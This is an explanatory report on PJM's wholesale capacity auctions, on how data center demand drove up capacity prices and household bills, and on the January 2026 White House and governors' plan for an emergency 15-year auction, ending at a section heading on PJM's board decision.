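# The White House plan to make data centers pay for new power plants in PJM

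## How PJM buys capacity and how the cost reaches household bills

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity markets for about 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. On 16 January 2026 the Trump administration and the governors of those 13 states asked PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants and to charge the cost to data centers, the buildings that house the computers for cloud services and artificial intelligence. This section explains what PJM's regular auctions buy and who pays for it.

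PJM directs the flow of power over 88,417 miles of transmission lines, plans new lines and administers the markets, according to a PJM press release (2026). The utilities and retail suppliers that buy in those markets pay three main charges. Energy charges pay for the electricity itself, which they buy a day ahead or in real time. Transmission charges pay for the lines. Capacity charges pay for commitments to be able to supply power when the grid needs it, and a plant's owner earns the payment even if the plant seldom runs. PJM's explainer *Capacity Market (RPM)* compares capacity to parking at a shopping mall, which builds enough spaces for Black Friday even though it may not need them all for the rest of the year.

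Monitoring Analytics (2026), the independent firm that reviews PJM's markets, calculated how much each charge contributed in the first half of 2026. The dollar figures below come from MyChesCo's regional news report on the findings, *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*. They are per megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy that one megawatt (MW), or 1,000 kilowatts, delivers in an hour.

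| Charge | Cost per MWh, January–June 2026 | Share of wholesale cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | $72.68 | 63.5% |
| Transmission | $19.88 | 17.4% |
| Capacity | $19.61 | 17.1% |
| Total, with smaller items | $114.50 | 100% |

So capacity is roughly a sixth of the wholesale cost, and the wholesale cost is itself only part of a household's bill.

PJM pays for capacity to address what economists call the "missing money" problem. Some plants run only when demand is near its peak, and they don't sell enough energy to cover their fixed costs. The Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025) describes capacity payments as one way to cover that shortfall, so that existing plants stay open and developers build new ones.

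From 1974 to 1999, each utility in PJM had to show two years ahead that it had enough capacity of its own or under contract, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. A daily capacity market followed in 1999. Its prices were near zero, far too low to pay for a new plant, and in 2007 PJM replaced it with the current auctions.

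### A base capacity auction, step by step

PJM buys capacity through its regular auction, formally called the Base Residual Auction. Each auction covers one delivery year, which runs from 1 June to 31 May.

PJM first estimates peak demand, the highest demand it expects in the delivery year. It models demand separately for each zone, usually one utility's area, and then adjusts for large new users that the utilities report, mostly data centers. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) put the peak for 2029/2030 at 171,916 MW. PJM scheduled that year's auction for December 2026.

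**The reserve.** Plants break down and forecasts can be wrong, so PJM needs more capacity than the forecast peak. It sizes the reserve to a long-standing industry standard under which demand should exceed supply on no more than one day in ten years. PJM simulates 40,300 years of hourly operation using 31 years of weather records, and adjusts the reserve until shortfalls occur on an average of 0.1 days per year (Lahvis and colleagues). Critics object that the standard counts how often shortfalls happen but ignores how large or long they are, and that it may lead PJM to buy more reliability than customers would choose to pay for. For 2029/2030, PJM (2026) put the reserve margin at 20.4%, which requires about 207,000 MW of installed capacity in total.

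The owner of a power plant can sell PJM the plant's **unforced capacity**, which is its maximum output reduced to reflect how much it can contribute when supply is tight. For example, PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* give gas combustion turbines without backup fuel a rating of 59%, so the owner of a 100 MW turbine of that type can sell 59 MW. This means that adding the turbine helps the grid through its riskiest hours about as much as adding a hypothetical 59 MW plant that never fails.

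In the same list, nuclear plants are rated at 96% and solar panels that track the sun at 7%. The ratings change from one auction to the next. The turbine's rating was 67% in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*, so its owner lost 8 MW of saleable capacity between two auctions even though the machine had not changed. Some market participants call the method a black box. Lahvis and colleagues report that Energy and Environmental Economics, a consultancy PJM hired to review the method, found room for improvement but judged it generally reasonable.

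**The reliability requirement.** PJM can now state its target in unforced capacity:

multiplier = (1 + reserve margin) × average rating of all plants

reliability requirement = forecast peak × multiplier

For 2029/2030 the multiplier is 0.9232, so the 171,916 MW peak gives a requirement of about 158,700 MW. The requirement is lower than the peak it has to cover because PJM discounts each plant's capacity. A multiplier of 0.9232 with a 20.4% reserve implies that the average plant counts for only about 77% of its size. PJM then subtracts the share of a few utilities that opt out of the auction and cover all of their own needs.

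**The demand curve.** In most auctions the buyers' bids show what they are willing to pay. Electricity customers mostly can't do this, because their retail rates shield them from wholesale prices in a shortage and give them no reason to cut back. PJM therefore draws the demand curve itself. As Lahvis and colleagues set out, it has three points:

- at 99% of the reliability requirement, the price is at its maximum;
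- at 101.5%, it is half the maximum;
- at 106%, it is zero.

The maximum depends on the cost of building a new reference plant, currently a gas combustion turbine. PJM takes 1.15 times the yearly revenue that the owner of such a plant would need, and subtracts 75% of what the plant would earn from selling energy and related services. The result can't fall below a fifth of the revenue needed. (A temporary cap and floor now override parts of the curve.)

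The curve is steep between its first two points, where each extra percentage point of supply, or about 1,600 MW, lowers the price by a fifth of the maximum. A small change in the forecast can therefore move the price a lot. Even so, the slope was meant to make prices steadier than they were in the older market, which used a vertical curve, with the same quantity demanded at any price. In 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve PJM's market rules, accepted the slope partly because it expected steadier prices to make new plants cheaper to finance.

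In their offers, plant owners state the lowest price at which they will take on the commitment, in dollars per MW of unforced capacity per day ($/MW-day). PJM requires nearly all existing plants to offer, so that owners can't hold some back to create a shortage. Companies that will cut their customers' power use on request, an arrangement called demand response, can choose whether to offer.

PJM also limits the prices many sellers can ask. It tests whether the market could meet its needs without a given supplier and the two largest others. When the market fails this test, as it has in nearly every auction since 2007, PJM caps the offers of existing plants. The cap generally reflects the costs an owner would avoid by closing the plant, minus the plant's expected earnings from selling energy.

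PJM accepts offers starting with the cheapest, until supply meets the demand curve. Every accepted seller in an area gets the same price, including those that offered to take less. Prices can differ between areas because transmission lines limit how much power an area can import. If an area needs a more expensive local plant, its price rises above the price elsewhere.

Economists have long argued over whether to pay every seller the same price. Defenders say a single price gives owners a reason to offer at their true cost, since a low offer doesn't reduce what they receive. Critics object that a price high enough to attract a few new plants is also paid to every old one. The July 2026 auction bought 138,318 MW, of which new plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied 525 MW, or 0.4%. At that volume, each extra dollar per MW-day adds about $50 million a year to the total cost.

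Sellers in PJM's capacity auction commit for one delivery year and face penalties if they fail to perform in certain emergencies. PJM designed the auction to take place three years ahead to leave time to build new plants. After a series of delays, it has been catching up on a compressed schedule. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the lead time for the July 2026 auction as about 23 months. The normal schedule is due to return with an auction in May 2027.

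### From the auction to the bill

PJM charges load-serving entities for capacity. These are the utilities and other suppliers that buy wholesale power for retail customers. Each one pays the capacity price in its zone multiplied by the demand it serves there. A supplier that owns a plant, or has a bilateral contract (a private agreement to pay a plant directly), can offer that plant into the auction and use the proceeds to offset its capacity charge. The auction price then has little effect on what its customers pay for the demand that the plant covers.

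The supplier recovers the cost from its customers. For one customer, the basic sum is:

annual capacity cost = share of peak demand in MW × price in $/MW-day × 365

A customer's share is the power they draw when demand across the whole system peaks. At a price of $100/MW-day, a household with a share of 3 kW, or 0.003 MW, would pay 0.003 × 100 × 365 = $109.50 a year, a little over $9 a month, before adjustments. One adjustment, the conversion to unforced capacity, would lower the annual figure to about $101 using the 2029/2030 multiplier.

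NRG's *Special Market Update* (2026), a power supplier's note to business customers, applies the same arithmetic to the July 2026 price of $325 and gets $118,625 a year for each MW. At that rate, capacity costs about $356 a year for the 3 kW household and $11.9 million for a data center with a 100 MW share. When new demand raises the auction price, existing customers' suppliers also pay the higher price on any capacity they have not hedged, which is the underlying cause of the dispute over who should pay for growth.

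How soon a change in capacity prices reaches a household's bill depends on its state and its supplier. In New Jersey, customers can choose a competing supplier or stay with default service from the local utility, which gets its power from suppliers that commit for three years. Those arrangements have generally not protected customers against rising capacity costs over the long term. Lahvis and colleagues cite PJM's view that going without such protection made sense during the long years of surplus, when buying at the market price was cheap. In other states, utilities still own their plants and work with regulators to plan for future demand. The same auction price can therefore raise household bills much more in one state than in another.

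FERC regulates wholesale rates, including what PJM charges for capacity. States regulate retail rates, including how a utility splits its costs between households and data centers.

PJM can't bill data centers separately. PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), released the same day as the request from the White House and the governors, says that PJM has authority over its relationship with load-serving entities but not over individual retail customers. PJM can assign more of the cost to the load-serving entity whose territory is growing, but the state decides whether the data center or everyone else in that territory pays.

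### Why a one-year price may not pay for a new plant

A gas plant lasts for decades, but each auction fixes its capacity income for only one year. Lahvis and colleagues cite building costs as high as $3,000 per kW for a new gas plant, against an estimate of $1,100 in 2022. At the higher figure, a 100 MW plant would cost $300 million. If it were an efficient combined-cycle plant, with the 78% rating used in the July 2026 auction, it would earn about $9.3 million from capacity in a year at $325/MW-day, or 3% of its building cost. It would also earn money from energy and could sell capacity again the next year, but nobody knows that year's capacity price when the bank is deciding on the loan. Prices rose from under $30/MW-day to over $300/MW-day within three consecutive auctions.

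New Jersey's Board of Public Utilities had already argued in 2006, when FERC was considering the present design, that yearly prices would swing too much to support the financing of new plants. FERC rejected the argument, and PJM bought enough capacity in every auction until the one for 2027/2028, held in December 2025. That record supported FERC's decision, but it was not much of a test of the design because demand grew slowly for most of that period.

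PJM's board has moved some way toward New Jersey's earlier position. In its January 2026 letter, the board calls the one-year commitment a comparatively short-term signal for such long-lived assets and says it may not provide the stable income investors need in a volatile market. As evidence, the board points to the many proposed plants that have signed agreements to connect to the grid but are not moving quickly to construction, despite historically high prices. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because developers also face slow permitting and a worldwide shortage of generating equipment, which would delay even a plant with a 15-year contract.

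Politics adds to the risk of investing in a new power plant. *Powering Reliability Through Market Design* (Graf, 2026), a presentation by PJM's chief economist, describes price swings that make economic sense but put "unsustainable stress" on the regional agreement behind the market. Even when prices are high, investors have to consider that officials may change the rules before the plant opens.

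A long bilateral contract would avoid much of this, and the auction rules do not prevent one. Few suppliers in New Jersey have wanted such contracts, and suppliers there have bought nearly all their capacity through the auctions. Their caution is understandable, since a supplier whose customers are free to leave could end up paying for a plant it no longer needs. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that one-year prices are not enough on their own and that longer commitments may be necessary. They also warn that such commitments put existing customers at risk, since someone must still pay for the plants if the forecast data centers never arrive.

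## Why capacity prices rose and how much data centers contributed

In July 2024 PJM's base capacity auction cleared at $269.92/MW-day in most of the region, about nine times the previous auction's price. Each of the three auctions since then has cleared at $325/MW-day or higher. The prices, costs and quantities below come from PJM's report on the July 2026 auction. The last column applies the household formula from the previous section to a home that draws 3 kW at the system peak, before adjustments.

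| Delivery year | Price ($/MW-day) | Total cost | Capacity bought (MW) | Shortfall (MW) | 3 kW household, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 147,479 | none | $32 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 135,684 | none | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 134,205 | 209 | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 134,478 | 6,517 | $365 |
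| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 138,318 | 6,831 | $356 |

The 209 MW shortfall for 2026/27, reported in Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), covers only the part of PJM that buys capacity through the auction. The whole region, including utilities that opt out and cover their own needs, was 139 MW above its requirement, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities. The 2027/28 auction was therefore the first to leave PJM as a whole short.

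The 2024/25 row is hard to compare with the others. Dominion Energy's territory, mostly in Virginia, had been outside the auction since 2022/23 and returned for 2025/26, which by itself raised the total cost. The amount of capacity bought still fell because PJM began rating plants by a stricter method. Price is a better basis for comparison than total cost or capacity bought, although the new ratings affect it slightly too.

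PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity in the July 2026 auction, and utilities that cover their own needs committed another 10,864 MW. The total of 149,182 MW is 6,831 MW below the requirement of 156,013 MW. Measured in installed capacity, PJM has a reserve of 14.7% instead of its 20% target. PJM says a gap of this size does not necessarily mean it will fail to serve customers, but it would have to run the grid with smaller reserves and more risk.

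The price reached the cap of $325 in every zone. Only 77 MW of the capacity offered went unsold, excluding plants that could commit only for the winter. The price was slightly lower than in the previous auction because the cap moves with the rating of a reference plant, Power Magazine explained, not because supply had eased. PJM's rules already required a backstop auction if three auctions in a row fell more than one percentage point below the reserve target, and this was the second in a row to do so.

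PJM warns that the $16.4 billion is not what customers will pay, because some suppliers have their own plants or bilateral contracts. It estimates that the total would have been $0.8 billion higher if there had been enough capacity to buy.

### What happened to household bills

For the 3 kW household, the jump in July 2024 works out to about $22 a month. Representative Frank Pallone gave a similar figure at a congressional hearing in March 2025, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, of roughly $25 a month for his constituents in New Jersey. Prices in that state's zones had been higher than in the rest of PJM, at $53.31/MW-day for 2024/25. Their price for 2027/28 is $333.69/MW-day, according to Lahvis and colleagues, an increase of about $26 a month for the same household.

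Lahvis and colleagues estimate that electricity bills in New Jersey rose by an average of between 17% and 20% from 2024 to 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports increases of up to 20% in some states.

Maryland shows how much the effect depends on location. After the July 2025 auction set a record, the state's consumer advocate wrote in *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices* that it expected slightly higher costs for many households, on top of much larger increases the year before. But it thought bills might fall slightly for Baltimore Gas and Electric customers after certain credits. The record regional price of $329 was lower than the previous year's price in their zone, which transmission limits had pushed to $466.35.

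Capacity was only part of the increase in bills. Monitoring Analytics found that the wholesale cost of power in PJM rose by $27.15/MWh in 2025, to $82.67. Energy accounted for $16.69 of the increase and capacity for $9.48, or about a third. More than half of the rise in energy prices came from fuel and other consumables. The 2025 average includes only seven months of the higher capacity price, so it understates the full-year effect, but the capacity auction alone still does not explain a 20% bill increase.

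The monitor has since estimated that data centers' effect on capacity prices came to $10.48/MWh from January to July 2026, or 9% of the wholesale cost of power (Utility Dive, 2026). The estimate excludes anything data centers added to energy and transmission costs.

### How the market monitor estimates the data centers' share

Monitoring Analytics calculates what each auction would have cost without data centers by removing their demand from the peak load forecast and keeping the plant owners' offers the same. It attributes the difference between that figure and the actual cost to data centers.

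The estimate for 2025/26 comes from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2025), and the estimates for the next two years come from its 2025 annual report. Joseph Bowring, the firm's president, gave his figure for the July 2026 auction to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Lahvis and colleagues compiled the effects on the amount of capacity bought.

| Delivery year | Cost attributed to data centers | Share of total cost | Increase in cost over the rerun | Increase in capacity bought |
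| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025/26 | $9.3 billion | 64% | 174% | 1.7% |
| 2026/27 | $7.3 billion | 45% | 82% | 0.7% |
| 2027/28 | $6.5 billion | 40% | 66% | 1.0% |
| 2028/29 | $6.3 billion | 38% | 62% | no figure |

Bowring's total for the four auctions is $29.4 billion, or 46% of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges.

The decline probably has more to do with the price cap than with data centers becoming less important. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand can't push it any higher. The monitor estimates that without the temporary cap and floor, data centers would have raised the cost of the 2026/27 and 2027/28 auctions by around 280%.

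Most of the capacity cost attributed to data centers comes from ones that did not yet exist when PJM held the auctions. For 2025/26, forecast data center load alone raised the cost by 115%, while existing and forecast load together raised it by 174%, according to the monitor, as quoted in RTO Insider. For 2027/28, forecast load accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion data center total, Utility Dive reported. Over the three auctions up to December 2025, it accounted for $21.3 billion of $23.1 billion.

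This split, unlike the combined figure, depends on the order in which the monitor removes the load. It removes the forecast data centers first, then the existing ones. The first step eases the shortage and leaves the price less far to fall, so the existing data centers' share is smaller than it would have been if the monitor had started with them.

The distinction still matters because customers are paying now to reserve capacity for data centers that may open late or never. In November 2026, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates urged PJM to delay the December auction until it had cut data centers from the forecast, arguing that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

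### How well the estimate holds up

An 82% increase in cost for 0.7% more capacity is what one would expect from PJM's auction when there are hardly any spare plants.

In the auction for 2024/25, about 8,500 MW of the capacity on offer went unsold. With that much to spare, PJM could meet extra demand by accepting the next-cheapest plant, and the price would barely move. In the next auction only about 1,000 MW went unsold, and the figure has stayed below 1,500 MW since. When almost every plant has already sold its capacity, extra demand can't bring in more supply, so the price rises along PJM's demand curve.

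Suppose supply is fixed at 140,000 MW and the reliability requirement is 137,900 MW. Supply is then 101.5% of the requirement, and on the current curve the price is half the maximum. If the requirement rises by 3,500 MW, or 2.5%, supply is only 99% of the requirement and the price doubles to the maximum. PJM pays the new price on all 140,000 MW.

So the size of the monitor's result is plausible. A bigger concern is that the rerun uses the same plants and offers, although owners would have behaved differently in a PJM without data centers. They would have expected lower prices, and some would probably have closed plants that are still running. Those closures would have pushed prices back up, so the rerun likely overstates how much data centers have added to prices over the long run. PJM gives a similar caution about its own simulation of the July 2026 auction without a price cap, because it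 does not know how the offers would have changed. The monitor's method is good for measuring how data centers affected a particular auction, given the plants then available, but it is less reliable for estimating what prices would have been if the industry had never come to PJM.

The monitor also overstates its result in places. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) puts the capacity costs that data centers have imposed on existing customers at $23 billion, but that is the increase in total auction revenue. Data centers running in the delivery year pay part of it, and suppliers with their own plants or long contracts avoid part of it. The cost to everyone else is therefore lower, though the monitor's published totals don't show by how much.

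According to the reruns, prices would have risen substantially even without data centers. The 2025/26 auction would still have cost about $5.4 billion, or roughly $110/MW-day, nearly four times the previous year's price.

### The other causes

PJM attributed the July 2024 price to plant retirements, rising demand, and new auction rules. The Congressional Research Service found that most observers accept all three reasons but disagree about how much each mattered.

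The Trump administration puts the most weight on power plant retirements. In its press release for the January 2026 plan, *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026), the Department of Energy blames PJM's policies and the Biden administration. The department says PJM forced nearly 17 gigawatts (17,000 MW) of reliable power plants offline during Biden's term.

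PJM's figures partly support this. Generating capacity within PJM that was eligible for its auctions fell by 5,000 MW between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 delivery years, just as the price jumped. But it then rose by more than 7,000 MW, to 193,379 MW for 2028/29, and the shortage appeared during that recovery. These totals overstate the recovery because they count every plant at its full capacity, and a megawatt of solar contributes much less than a megawatt of coal when supply is tight. Coal owners offered about 3,300 MW less unforced capacity for 2028/29 than for 2025/26.

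The claim that PJM "forced" plants to close is harder to accept. PJM does not own power plants, and it sometimes arranges to pay owners to delay closing a plant when the closure would endanger the grid. Low prices encourage owners to close plants, and capacity had sold for $50/MW-day or less in each of the three auctions before the jump.

**Plant ratings.** PJM first used its current method for rating plants in the July 2024 auction. It had revised the method partly because many gas plants failed during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, and the revision lowered most plants' ratings. In its first analysis of that auction, in September 2024, the monitor put much of the blame on market design, writing that prices reflected, "in significant part, PJM decisions about the definition of supply and demand". It estimated the effect of data centers later, in the seventh part of the same series,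 which the American Public Power Association summarized.

Lower ratings matter less for PJM as a whole than they seem to, because the reliability requirement is partly based on the average rating. When the average falls, both PJM's supply and the requirement shrink. The average fell from 79.69% to 76.99% between the 2025/26 and 2026/27 auctions, according to a results presentation by PJM (2025). The requirement rose by only about 1%, although the forecast peak rose by 3.5%.

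The reserve margin does not cancel out in this way. *27/28 BRA Results*, a PJM presentation (Langbein, 2025), shows it rising over two years from 17.8% to 19.1% and then to 20%. At the 2027/28 forecast peak, that increase of 2.2 percentage points comes to about 3,600 MW of installed capacity, or 2,800 MW after the discount for reliability, which is large compared with that year's shortfall of 6,517 MW.

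Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM more than the monitor does. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells an energy model to clients, and spent six months rebuilding the model PJM uses to set its reserve. Their article, *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, estimates that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They see PJM's auction design and modeling as the main reason bills rose. PJM's own consultants judged the rating method more favorably, so the $12 billion is best treated as a disputed estimate.

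One of the disputed rules has since changed. PJM had chosen not to count certain plants as capacity even though it was paying them to stay open. RTO Insider's *PJM Market Monitor Releases Second Section of 2025/26 Capacity Auction Report* describes the monitor's 2024 test of how that choice affected the auction. In the July 2026 auction, PJM entered specific plants of this kind at a price of zero. The auction still cleared at the price cap, so this rule can't be the main reason for the current shortage.

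New plants must go through PJM's interconnection queue to get approval to connect to the grid. PJM used to study applications one at a time in the order they arrived, and a surge of requests, many of them speculative, overwhelmed the process. Lahvis and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found new gas projects took an average of 7.4 years from application to agreement, while a data center can be running in two or three.

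PJM now studies projects in groups and asks for larger deposits as they advance. The first full round drew 811 applications for about 220,000 MW. The queue helps explain why so few new plants were ready when demand rose sharply, but not why projects with signed agreements have stalled. When developers asked PJM for more time between 2023 and 2025, they cited state or local permits for 29% of the projects and supply chain problems for 23%.

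PJM postponed several auctions while it and FERC reworked the rules, including limits on how cheaply state-subsidized plants could offer their capacity. The July 2024 auction was for a delivery year that began less than 11 months later, too soon for anyone to build a gas combustion turbine in response to the price. Planning and building one typically took about 40 months, according to a 2023 engineering estimate that Lahvis and colleagues cite.

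The delays probably made the price jump worse by leaving little time for new supply, but auctions held on time might not have prevented it. A 2022 auction for 2025/26 would have relied on an older forecast, made before much of the expected growth in data centers, and the price might have been too low to attract new plants.

### How far the explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations can be true at once. When the market is only a few thousand megawatts short, adding that much supply or removing that much demand would lower the price a lot. Adding up the results of separate reruns makes little sense, because removing the data centers and keeping the retired plants would each relieve the same shortage.

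For the 2027/28 auction, Calpine Energy Solutions' *PJM's 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025), a power supplier's note to customers, attributes 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW increase in forecast demand to data centers. Adding reserves and converting to unforced capacity makes that about 4,700 MW, or nearly three-quarters of the shortfall. The higher reserve margin since 2025/26 accounts for another 2,800 MW. Together they exceed the shortfall, even without counting any plant closures.

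PJM attributes that shortfall to an unprecedented surge in data center load and to "the realities of global supply chain friction". The monitor would agree about the surge but not about the remedy. It sees continuing to connect large data centers without enough capacity to serve them as a regulatory choice, and thinks those data centers should have to bring new generation or accept being cut off first in a shortage.

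Some of the disagreements are harder to reconcile. If Boswall and colleagues are right that PJM's reserve model is wrong, customers have been paying to meet a mistaken target. The Energy Department and the monitor also disagree about what went wrong. The department blames the closures and treats data centers as growth that PJM should have been ready for. The monitor holds that without data centers, supply would not have been so tight or prices so high in the last three auctions it has reviewed in full.

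The evidence suggests that the causes changed over time. Retirements, new rules and late auctions probably explain a good part of the first jump, since the monitor's rerun leaves the 2025/26 price at nearly four times the earlier level. They explain less of the shortage since then, which grew while generating capacity in PJM was rising. PJM expects peak demand to increase by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, and attributes about 30,000 MW of that increase to data centers.

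## What the White House and the governors asked for in January 2026

On 12 January 2026, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he never wanted Americans "to pay higher Electricity bills because of Data Centers" and that the companies that build data centers must "pay their own way". He named Microsoft as the first company to agree to changes (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Microsoft announced its changes the next day, promising to pay more for the electricity its data centers use, including the cost of any new infrastructure they need (Plautz 2026, *Trump wants data centers to pay for power*). Its president, Brad Smith, called it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to bear added electricity costs for AI. Microsoft planned to ask utilities and regulators to raise its rates, according to E&E News' *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*.

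Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, was more guarded, saying data centers would "continue to pay for the energy they use". This promise is weaker than the one Trump wanted because it leaves out data centers' effect on everyone else's capacity price. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, told Plautz that communities should not have to depend on the industry's goodwill and that the country still needed a moratorium on new data centers.

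Trump's premise is stronger in PJM than nationally. Plautz cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found data centers were not the main cause of rising electricity costs nationwide. Prices generally fell in states where demand grew, although households did not always benefit.

### How 13 governors came to sign

The governors had been organizing since June 2025, when their staff met in Washington and proposed that states choose two members of PJM's board, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*. Ten governors wrote to the board to ask for a meeting about the seats. In September all 13 states held a conference in Philadelphia, where 11 governors announced plans to form a permanent group, the PJM Governors' Collaborative.

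Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had also pressed PJM on his own. He took legal action over capacity prices in 2024, won a settlement that capped them for two auctions, and threatened to pull his state out of PJM. The governors of Pennsylvania, Virginia, New Jersey and Maryland had worked with the Data Center Coalition and two utility companies on a proposal to help data centers bring their own power plants.

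The agreement with the White House came together much faster. A Shapiro aide said the White House had proposed the meeting, the signing and its support for the price cap all within a week (Kramer, 2026, *Shapiro backs plan with Trump admin to slow rising electricity prices*). According to the aide, Shapiro would attend only if the administration backed an extension of the cap, and the emergency auction was the White House's idea. This is one side's account, but it would explain why the document combines a limit on what existing plants earn with a long guarantee for new ones.

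Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who lead the White House's National Energy Dominance Council on energy policy, signed the Statement of Principles for the administration. Thirteen governors also signed, eight Democrats and five Republicans. They included the governors of Illinois, Indiana, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, although the Department of Energy described the group as Mid-Atlantic governors.

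*US Data Center Demand* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, dates the signing to 15 January. Officials announced the agreement the next day at the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the White House. Shapiro, Wes Moore of Maryland, Glenn Youngkin of Virginia and Laura Swett joined the two secretaries there, according to CBS News' *Trump administration calls on tech companies to pay energy bill*. Swett chairs FERC, which would have to rule on whatever PJM filed. Youngkin and New Jersey's Phil Murphy left office within days, so their successors inherited the agreement.

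### What the signers asked for

The Statement contains six requests to PJM and one commitment by the governors, according to the Maryland, Pennsylvania and Delaware consumer advocates' *Reliability Backstop Mechanism* (2026).

The signers mainly wanted PJM to hold an auction, starting no later than September 2026, to buy capacity from new plants at a price guaranteed for 15 years. PJM's rules allowed this only after three regular auctions in a row had failed to buy enough capacity, and by January 2026 only one had. The signers also wanted PJM to skip further consultation. It had just spent four months on the Critical Issue Fast Path (CIFP), its accelerated procedure for hearing from power companies, states, consumer groups and others. The signers wrote that "no further CIFP processes are necessary", as quoted in *Exploring the New Math Puzzle of a PJM Intervention*, a commentary by Arushi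 Sharma Frank published the same day by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

It was less clear which kinds of plant could take part. The administration spoke of "baseload" plants, meaning coal, gas and nuclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wants Gas for AI Boom, But Building Plants Takes Years* (2026). Latham & Watkins' summary of the Statement refers more broadly to new capacity resources. At the announcement, Moore called for an "all-of-the-above" strategy that included solar and wind.

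The signers proposed that PJM first charge the cost of the new power plants to load-serving entities that have new data centers, unless those data centers had procured their own new capacity or agreed to be curtailable, meaning that the grid could cut their power in a shortage. PJM would then divide any remaining cost among load-serving entities based on their "remaining net short position", which is roughly the capacity an entity needs minus what it already owns or has under contract.

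In the second step, the governors would "use all available authorities" to have state regulators design rates that pass the charge on to data centers.

Under the provision for remaining costs, a supplier with no new data centers could also be charged, but Burgum promised to power the region "without charging its citizens a cent". In a May 2026 letter, PJM (2026) warned the governors that if a state had no suitable rates in place by the time of the auction, the cost could fall on other consumers there. It asked the governors to act as soon as possible.

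The administration added in a Department of Energy fact sheet, *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026), that data centers should pay for the new plants "whether they show up and use the power or not". Sharma Frank attributes this requirement to the Statement itself, but it doesn't appear in the summaries of the Statement by Latham & Watkins or by Hug (2026), in *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction*. The requirement would be hard to apply because a data center that never opens has no electricity bill, so someone would need a contract with its developer beforehand.

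**Limiting the regular capacity price.** The signers asked PJM to extend the price collar from Shapiro's settlement to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30. The collar sets a cap of about $325/MW-day and a floor of about $175/MW-day. Shapiro's office said the cap would save consumers up to $27 billion over several years.

The White House and the governors asked PJM to count a large new user in its demand forecast only if the user had made a serious commitment, such as signing an electric service agreement or posting collateral. They wanted PJM to avoid buying capacity for speculative projects. The National Governors Association cites an analysis by the consultancy Grid Strategies that found utilities across the country might be overstating new demand by as much as 40%.

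The signers wanted PJM to speed up its studies of plants already waiting to connect, and to give priority to any that won a contract in the emergency auction. The National Governors Association describes a 150-day limit on future studies, while Hug describes 150 days as an objective that FERC had already set in a 2023 order. Faster studies would help with only part of the delay, since Sharma Frank points out that a memo can't quickly supply transformers or engineers.

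Finally, the signers asked PJM to return to "market fundamentals" by starting to reform the capacity market immediately and having the changes ready for the May 2027 auction. They thus treated the price collar and the 15-year contracts as temporary. They left PJM and its stakeholders about 16 months to settle the hardest question, which was what should replace the current market.

### Two versions of the auction, and the $15 billion

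Under the Statement, PJM would buy the capacity and charge load-serving entities, and the states would try to pass the cost on. Early news reports described a different kind of auction. Kramer, writing before the text was generally available, reported that technology companies would bid for 15-year contracts for power from new plants. Behr (2026) wrote in *White House, states plunge into power market politics* that the signers wanted PJM to broker contracts between data center developers and power plants.

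A company that bids for a contract has to reveal how much power it expects to need and must then pay for it. Kramer considered this an advantage of the plan because it would make future demand clearer. If PJM does the buying, it has to estimate that demand, and what a data center owes depends on rates its state may not have set yet.

The Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) added to the confusion by saying that a coalition of leading technology companies had "committed to funding this new generation capacity". It named none of the companies, and no technology company signed the Statement.

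The $15 billion figure in many news reports about the plan comes from the same announcements. The Department of Energy said the signers were urging PJM to improve reliability "by building more than $15 billion of reliable baseload power generation". The Interior Department said the administration had secured an agreement with several states to advance more than $15 billion in projects, which sounds much closer to a list of actual plants. Neither department showed how it arrived at the number, and the law firms' summaries of the Statement don't mention it.

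The $15 billion is best read as a rough construction budget. Lahvis and colleagues put the cost of a new gas plant at up to $3,000 per kW. At that price, $15 billion would pay for 5,000 MW. Efficient gas plants are rated at 78%, so this would provide about 3,900 MW of unforced capacity, or 60% of the 6,517 MW shortfall in the auction that prompted the plan. Sharma Frank mentions 7,500 MW of new capacity, which would fit the budget only if plants cost $2,000 per kW.

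### What PJM's board decided the same day

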